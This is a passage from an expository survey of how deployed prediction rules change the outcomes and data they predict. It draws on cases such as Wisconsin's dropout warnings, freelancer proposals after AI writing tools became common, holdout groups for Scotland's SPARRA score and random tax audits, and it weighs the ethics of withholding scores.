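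A rough calculation from the labels shows that a modest benefit would have had little effect on the ranking. It assumes that the high-risk label raised graduation in that group from 65% to the observed 70%. The last column gives ranking accuracy, measured as before, with ties counting as half.

| Effect of help on high-risk students | Their graduation rate | Ranking accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
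| None | 65% | 77% |
| 5 points | 70% | 76% |
| Brings them level with low-risk students | 97% | 58% |

A benefit of 5 points hardly changes accuracy, because the groups were more than 25 points apart. If the schools had succeeded completely, as the system's designers would most have wanted, the labels would have seemed almost useless as predictions. The good ranking therefore rules out complete success, but it is compatible with every effect in the confidence interval, so it can't show whether the system was worth running.

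The features also help explain the stability. Perdomo and colleagues fitted one model using all the available features and another using only features of the student's school and district, such as spending and average test scores. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk, 61% graduated on time under the full model's ranking and 68% under the other's. Much of the risk can therefore be predicted from where a student goes to school, and a counsellor who sees a label can't change the district's wealth or segregation.

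They argue from this that the state could target schools instead of individuals and lose nothing. The argument depends on help adding about the same number of points for either group of students. If help worked best for the students struggling most, individual scores would be more useful than they allow. They acknowledge that targeting schools would overlook struggling students in good districts. But it would let the state offer help that can't be given to one child at a time, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his colleagues caution against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

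Wisconsin's long record provides less evidence about retraining than its length suggests. The state refitted its models every year, but it could use students' records only after they had finished high school. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. If earlier models followed the same schedule, the last one in the evaluation, from 2016–17, was trained only on data from students who had been in eighth grade by 2011–12, before any scores were available. The study would then cover the first effects of deployment, and any feedback from refitting on students who had received warnings would have come later.

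### When the cost of manipulation collapses

The features in Wisconsin were hard for anyone to change, but cover letters show how quickly a feature can become easy to change. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. It examines what employers infer from a proposal. It does not involve a fitted decision rule, so it can't show how one performs after deployment.

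Galdin and Silbert's study shows what happened to the tailoring of freelancers' proposals, a feature that a hiring rule might well have used. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and used click records to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the application. Before tools such as ChatGPT became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, a considerable advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and freelancers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job.

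After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job. In April 2023 the website introduced its own tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with that tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

The old link between tailored proposals and ability depended on the effort of writing them. Any freelancer could have written one, but in the model that Galdin and Silbert fitted to the earlier data, the effort was easier for abler workers, so more of them found it worthwhile. Once a tool does the writing, everyone can send a tailored proposal with almost no effort. Raising the standard would not restore the difference between workers. It did so for the college when all applicants had equal access to coaching, but only because coaching was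 expensive.

Other changes over the same years could also have weakened the link. Language models may have made the freelancers more productive or changed which jobs employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but nobody observed such a shift in actual hiring.

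Studies disagree about whether AI writing tools help the applicants who use them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) tracked freelancers on one website before and after they gained access to its writing tool, and compared the change with that among freelancers without access. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of an employer's reply, and people who had written poorly before improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters but did not lead to more interview invitations, because they mostly improved the standardised passages that recruiters paid less attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants had used such tools placed more value on good letters written by people.

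Employers and recruiters could thus change how they read letters, but a rule fitted to records from 2022 would have kept scoring tailored proposals highly until somebody refitted it. A strategy-robust rule like the one Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya would have been vulnerable too, because it relies on the designer's earlier measurements of how much effort it takes people to change their behavior. The effort of writing fell almost to zero within a few years, for reasons unrelated to hiring.

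### Who changed the data

The Wisconsin system was meant to work through help, one of the four routes by which a prediction can change what it predicts, but the effect of that help turned out to be weak. Colombia's score failed mainly because staff falsified the features. The freelancers changed their own behaviour, but in response to employers' judgement rather than a rule. The mortgage case combines two routes. Staff behaviour changed because lenders stopped collecting soft information, and the recorded outcomes had a gap because the old records covered only borrowers who had passed the lenders' checks.

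| Case | Who changed | What changed | What refitting could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Lenders | The link between recorded facts and default | Correct the predictions, but only after defaults appear |
| Colombia | Mainly municipal officials | The recorded features | Little, because the new inputs would also be false |
| Wisconsin | Possibly schools | Graduation, by an uncertain amount | Correct the percentages; the ranking already worked |
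| Freelancers | Applicants | The link between tailoring and completed work | Stop rewarding tailoring, but not recover the lost information |

The theory of strategic classification concentrates on the person being scored, but in the mortgage and Colombian cases the decisive changes came from the lenders and officials who collected applicants' information. A family that knows the formula can use that knowledge only once, and has to hide a television or borrow a child to do so. An official who knows it can enter qualifying answers for thousands of families in a day, and a lender can skip the same questions for every loan it sells. A designer who measured only how hard it is for households to change their features would badly underestimate how much the data could change.

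## Designs that separate the rule's effect from ordinary drift

When a deployed rule becomes less accurate, routine records seldom show whether the rule itself or ordinary drift is the cause. A rule gives everyone with the same features the same score, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effect of the features. Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. If the prediction depends only on a borrower's debts, the bank never sees two borrowers with equal debts and different interest rates, so it can't tell how many defaults are caused by debt and how many by the extra interest.

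Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, analyse when the two effects can be separated. They assume that the score changes outcomes but not features. Let *x* be a borrower's debts and *p* the predicted risk, both measured relative to the average borrower. Suppose the truth is

actual risk = 0.6*x* + 0.4*p*

and the bank's rule sets *p* = *x*. Three explanations then fit the bank's records equally well, but they disagree about what a new rule would do:

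| Explanation of actual risk | Under the current rule | If the bank halved every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6*x* + 0.4*p* (true) | *x* | 0.8*x* |
| Debts alone: *x* | *x* | *x* |
| The prediction alone: *p* | *x* | 0.5*x* |

Data on more borrowers wouldn't help distinguish the three explanations, because every borrower fits all of them. Adding the old predictions to the data can even make a model less accurate. In a simulation based on US census records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fitted a model to both features and past predictions. The fitted model matched the third explanation, and under a new rule it did worse than a model fitted to the features alone.

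The simplest solution is to add some randomness to the scores. If two borrowers have equal debts but their predictions differ by 0.1 only by chance, and their risks then differ by 0.04 on average, the effect of the prediction must be 0.4. In the simulation, which had 200,000 people, even a little noise was enough. If the noise is halved, however, a bank needs about four times as many borrowers for an equally precise estimate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation hinders lenders who might want to set interest rates at random.

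The bank can also measure its rule's effect if the rule is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome. Suppose the rule is *p* = *x* + 0.5*x*² and actual risk is *x* + 0.2*x*². If debts directly affect default only in a straight line, the curved part of the risk must come from the prediction, and dividing 0.2 by 0.5 gives the correct effect, 0.4. But if the direct effect of debts is also curved, the bank will attribute that curve to the prediction and can't detect the mistake from its records. Hardt's method of measuring feedback from two rounds of retraining also avoids randomness, but it relies on the assumption that nothing else changes between the rounds.

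All these methods require the bank to have stored the predictions it made at the time, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say research data sets rarely include. The methods also assume that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome. That assumption fails when, for example, a school moves a tutor from one pupil to another with a worse score.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

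When a rule sorts people into a few labels, the label changes abruptly at each cutoff, which allows a regression discontinuity comparison like the one in Wisconsin. The comparison works only if people just above and just below the cutoff are alike except for their label, which was not true of Colombia's poverty score.

This comparison doesn't require withholding a useful service from anyone, but it uses very little of the data. In Wisconsin, the main estimate used fewer than 1% of the students with known outcomes, so the range of plausible effects was very wide.

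The comparison also provides little information about anyone far from the cutoff. Suppose a high-risk label raises the graduation rate by 5 percentage points for students near the cutoff, whose predicted chance of graduating is about 75%. The comparison will give 5 points whether the label does nothing for students with a predicted chance of 40% or raises their graduation rate by 15 points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that labels can reveal the effect for everyone if a given label adds the same amount whatever a person's features are. Schools have little reason to expect that, since the students who are struggling most may need a different kind of help.

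### Holdout groups

A holdout group covers the whole range of scores. A health service randomly chooses some patients for whom it calculates no score, and their doctors treat them as they would have without one. Suppose 10% of patients had an emergency hospital admission in the year before deployment. Three years later the rate is 12% in the holdout group and 9% among patients with scores. Ordinary drift has raised the rate by 2 points, and using the scores has lowered it by 3. An analyst with only the scored patients' records would have seen a fall of 1 point.

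The health service can also use the holdout group's records to refit the score, because those records show patients' risk without the score's influence. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. Doctors had reasons for not treating those patients, possibly including the score.

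Scotland's SPARRA score (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which predicts each person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months, might benefit from such a group. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024), Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted the fourth version to records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see scores from the third. If doctors used those scores to prevent admissions, the new version will understate those patients' risk, a problem Liley and colleagues had warned about in their work on refitting after interventions.

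A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one in the meantime. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total = *n* × *k*₁ + (*N* − *n*) × *k*₂(*n*)

Here *N* is the number of patients and *n* is the number held out. The average cost per patient is *k*₁ without a score and *k*₂(*n*) with a score fitted to *n* patients. *k*₂ falls as *n* grows.

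Suppose a region has 100,000 patients and each emergency admission counts as a loss of 1. Without a score, 10% of patients are admitted. With a perfect score, doctors could reduce this to 8%, and a score fitted to *n* patients gives a rate of 8% plus 20/*n*. The next table shows the number of admissions.

| Patients held out | Admissions in the holdout group | Admissions among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
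| 2,000 | 200 | 8,820 | 9,020 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 7,980 | 8,480 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,380 | 8,380 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,480 | 8,480 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 4,020 | 9,020 |

The best choice is to hold out 10,000 patients. Of these, 1,000 are admitted, about 200 more than if a perfect score had been available for them. If the region is unsure of the numbers, it should err towards a larger group, because holding out 5,000 too few patients leads to 100 extra admissions, compared with about 33 for holding out 5,000 too many.

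In this example, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. A country with 10 million patients, 100 times as many, would hold out 100,000 of them, or 1%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find the same pattern whenever a score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients used to fit it. The share of people without a score can therefore be very small in large populations.

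Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked through a more realistic case, a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years, with aspirin given to the 10% of women at highest predicted risk. One method gave a best holdout size of about 10,300 and another about 13,300, both roughly 3% of the women. They used synthetic data because they had no access to the original patient data. The formula they print also leaves treated women with 37% of their original risk, although the trial they cite found 63%, so their case counts are less trustworthy than their general approach.

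They also compare holdout groups with the alternatives as the population grows. If patients' true risk keeps drifting, the excess cost per patient doesn't shrink with population size when the score is never refitted, or is refitted on patients whose care it influenced. With well-chosen holdout groups and frequent enough refits, it shrinks towards zero, and their bound on it falls to a tenth when the population is 1,000 times larger. The proof assumes that a score is more useful the more accurately it predicts what patients' risk would be without its influence.

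Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn what a high-risk patient looks like and apply that knowledge to the holdout group. To prevent this, a health service can hold out whole medical practices instead of individuals. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trial in Wales that used a similar design to test a score for emergency admissions. It was a stepped-wedge trial, which introduced the score in different places at randomly chosen times and used the places still waiting for it as the comparison. However, practices differ in their patients, so a few held-out practices may represent the country poorly.

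### Random audits and selective labels

A holdout group works when the health service eventually learns what happened to every patient. But a bank learns about repayment only for the loans it granted, and a tax authority learns what people actually owed only when it audits their returns. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The remedy is to make some decisions at random, so that every kind of case could have its outcome recorded.

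Suppose a tax authority's model flags 100 of 2,100 returns. Auditors inspect all 100 and find that 70 understate the tax due. They also inspect 100 of the other 2,000 returns, chosen at random, and find that 20 understate it. Each random audit represents 20 returns, so about 400 of the unflagged returns understate the tax, far more than the 70 found by following the model. If the authority pooled its 200 audits without weighting them, it would estimate that 45% of all returns understate the tax. Counting each random audit 20 times corrects the estimate to 22%.

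The authority can now refit its model on both groups and learn which of the unflagged returns it should have suspected. To do this, it used half its audits on returns that were much less likely to be wrong, and inspected 80 honest taxpayers. It also has to assume that auditors find the true amount.

The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, audits a random sample of returns to estimate the total tax that people owe but don't pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency on combining these audits with the ones meant to catch misreporting. Their paper, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), proposes choosing returns with known probabilities that are higher where the model predicts a larger recovery. On the agency's data, the method estimated the total without bias and recovered about as much money as the methods it was compared with. Ensign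 and colleagues' correction for police patrols uses the same principle.

Random audits show what the audited taxpayers owed, but not how an audit changes what they report in later years. To measure that, the agency would have to compare their later returns with those of similar taxpayers it had not audited.

### Estimating the outcome without the intervention

An organisation that can't randomise can try to estimate what would have happened without its help. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argue in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that a model meant to guide decisions should predict the outcome under a specified decision, such as no treatment, and that analysts should test it against that outcome. They illustrate this with data from a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate.

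Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same recorded features and a 30% risk of a complication if untreated. Doctors choose 600 of them at random and give them a treatment that halves the risk, so 15% of the treated patients and 30% of the others suffer the complication. A standard model, fitted to everyone, predicts 21%. A model fitted only to the untreated patients predicts 30%, which is the correct risk without treatment.

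But doctors probably don't choose at random. Say they treat the 600 patients who look worse in person, whose risk without treatment is 40%, and leave 400 whose risk is 15%. The average risk without treatment is still 30%, but a model fitted to the untreated patients predicts 15%. The method works only if the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. It also needs some untreated patients of every kind, and a hospital that strictly follows a cutoff has no untreated patients above it.

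Coston and colleagues use doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated. If either model is right, the estimate is right in large samples. This protects against a badly chosen formula in one of the models, but not against missing information about why doctors treated someone.

Unlike a holdout group, the method doesn't require withholding the score from some patients, but it needs much better records. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of health care has such records yet. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even a complete list of treatments wouldn't show which ones a doctor chose because of the score. That matters a great deal for estimating risk under ordinary care without the score, since doctors would still have treated some of the same patients, but less for estimating risk without treatment.

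### How fast rules age on their own

A rule can go out of date even if nobody responds to it, and the faster it does, the more often an organisation needs fresh data. *Moving Targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) studied proxy means tests using national surveys from six low- and middle-income countries and found that the tests' accuracy fell by somewhat less than two percentage points a year. Aid programmes typically wait five to eight years before updating them.

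Aiken and colleagues attribute the decline to two causes. The formula becomes outdated as the link between traits and poverty changes, and the recorded traits become outdated as households change after their interview. Refitting the formula fixes only the first problem, and new interviews fix only the second. Most of this decline is probably ordinary drift, because answers to national surveys don't normally decide who gets aid. Surveys don't fully exclude the rule's effect, though, since Indonesian households asked about televisions in an aid census apparently kept denying that they owned one in a later survey.

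Liley, Bohner and colleagues fitted a version of Scotland's SPARRA risk score once, as of May 2014, and applied it to updated patient records at five dates up to May 2017. They found no significant loss of accuracy, but when they calculated each person's score once and kept it for two or three years, accuracy gradually declined. For these patients, updating the records mattered more than refitting the formula.

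Version 3 of the Scottish score was in use throughout, so whatever effect it had was present both in the data used to fit the new formula and in the data used to test it. The test shows that ordinary drift and the effect of an unchanged score together did little damage to the new formula's predictions over three years. It doesn't show that doctors ignored the scores, and the score's effect may change when doctors start to see version 4. Still, the result suggests that Scotland could refit rarely and so would need fewer holdout groups.

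### Counting the people who respond

Suppose an organisation tries a rule on a sample of people before introducing it everywhere. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what the reactions in the sample reveal about the wider population. If *m* of *n* people in a random sample change in response to the rule, they use *m*/*n* to estimate the share who would respond in the population. With 95% confidence, the true share is below about

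*m*/*n* + 1.645 × √[(*m*/*n*)(1 − *m*/*n*)/*n*]

They illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres could use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, and the training could then make the predictions wrong. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3.0%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The formula gives an upper limit of 3.1%.

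The 3.1% is an upper limit on how many people changed, but it doesn't show that a prediction caused any of the changes. People who have just lost their jobs change for many other reasons. Rodemann and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and point out that the data contain no record of predictions. A holdout group would help here too. If 3.0% of people with predictions changed and 2.6% of people without them did, the predictions would account for only 0.4 percentage points.

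The response rate also doesn't measure how far people moved or in which direction. Rodemann and colleagues therefore have to allow for the worst case, in which people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite. They combine the response rate with limits on how strongly data can react, and conclude with 95% confidence that the refitted model's error on the original population exceeds its error in the sample by at most 0.3. Nearly all of that margin, 0.29, comes from the 3% who changed. The error is measured in logarithmic loss, on which giving everyone a 50% chance scores 0.69, so a margin of 0.3 is too wide to reassure a job centre much.

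Rodemann and colleagues conclude that an organisation faces a trade-off between changing people's outcomes and learning from them. They simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and the guarantee weakened as the share rose. They suggest deploying the model fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the reactions from later rounds to estimate the response rate more precisely. Four rounds would halve the margin of error in the formula above. But if the organisation observes the same people each time, the rounds aren't independent, and the gain will be smaller.

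The sample also has to resemble the population. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests new route predictions on users in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. City drivers may have more alternative routes than suburban drivers, so even a large sample from San Francisco could give the wrong response rate for the whole area.

### Is it acceptable to withhold a score?

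The main objection to a holdout group is that doctors should use whatever helps their patients. Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a holdout group is defensible depends on the score. They consider one defensible for SPARRA because an emergency admission within a year is not an immediate danger and doctors have plenty of other information about their patients. Patients in the group can still have any treatment.

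They reach the opposite conclusion about the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff. A patient could die if a warning is missed, and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. Inaccurate scores also do the most harm in such cases, so the hospitals with the most reason to want clean data are the least able to justify collecting them this way.

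Asking for volunteers would partly meet the objection, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a score refitted on them may be wrong for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids this bias but could damage trust if patients found out later. Chislett and colleagues also note that medical trials are usually justified by real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and that this justification applies only until someone has established that the score helps. This is a good reason to create the holdout group at the start. Wisconsin used its dropout warnings for over a decade, and researchers still could not say whether they helped.

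Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical *not* to hold anyone out, since without a holdout group the scores would become less accurate for the whole population. This argument is stronger the faster the score goes out of date. A health service would find it hard to justify a permanent holdout group for a formula that stays accurate for three years, as the Scottish one did.

One compromise is to randomise only near the cutoff. Suppose a school district has tutors for 1,000 students. It could give 800 places to the students at highest risk and draw lots for the other 200 among the next 400 on the list. Those 400 have similar predicted risks, so choosing among them by lot does little harm even if the predictions are good. The lottery provides more data than comparing students just above and below a single cutoff, and chance alone decides which of the 400 get a tutor. But it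 doesn't show how tutoring affects the 800 students at highest risk. If tutoring helps them a lot, a refitted model would understate their risk the most.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose another way to reduce the harm, which is to hold patients out only in the period just before each refit. This suits outcomes that appear within days or weeks. But SPARRA predicts admissions over 12 months, so even a single holdout group would have to go without scores for a year if doctors could act on a score at any time.

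Limited capacity also makes a holdout group easier to defend. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, a study of the SPARRA score, points out that family doctors can't offer preventive care to everyone who might benefit. If a practice has 100 appointments for such care, withholding some patients' scores doesn't reduce that number, but the practice allocates the appointments less accurately. A patient may still miss an appointment she would have had if her doctor had seen her score.

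Limited capacity also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, half of them in a holdout group, and each appointment prevents the same small amount of illness whoever receives it. Before the score was introduced, each half got 50 appointments. Once doctors can see high scores in the other half, they give that half 70 appointments and the holdout group 30. The scored patients do better than the holdout group, but the practice as a whole prevents no more illness than before. To find out whether the score helps overall, the health service would have to compare practices that use the score with practices that don't, each with its own appointments.
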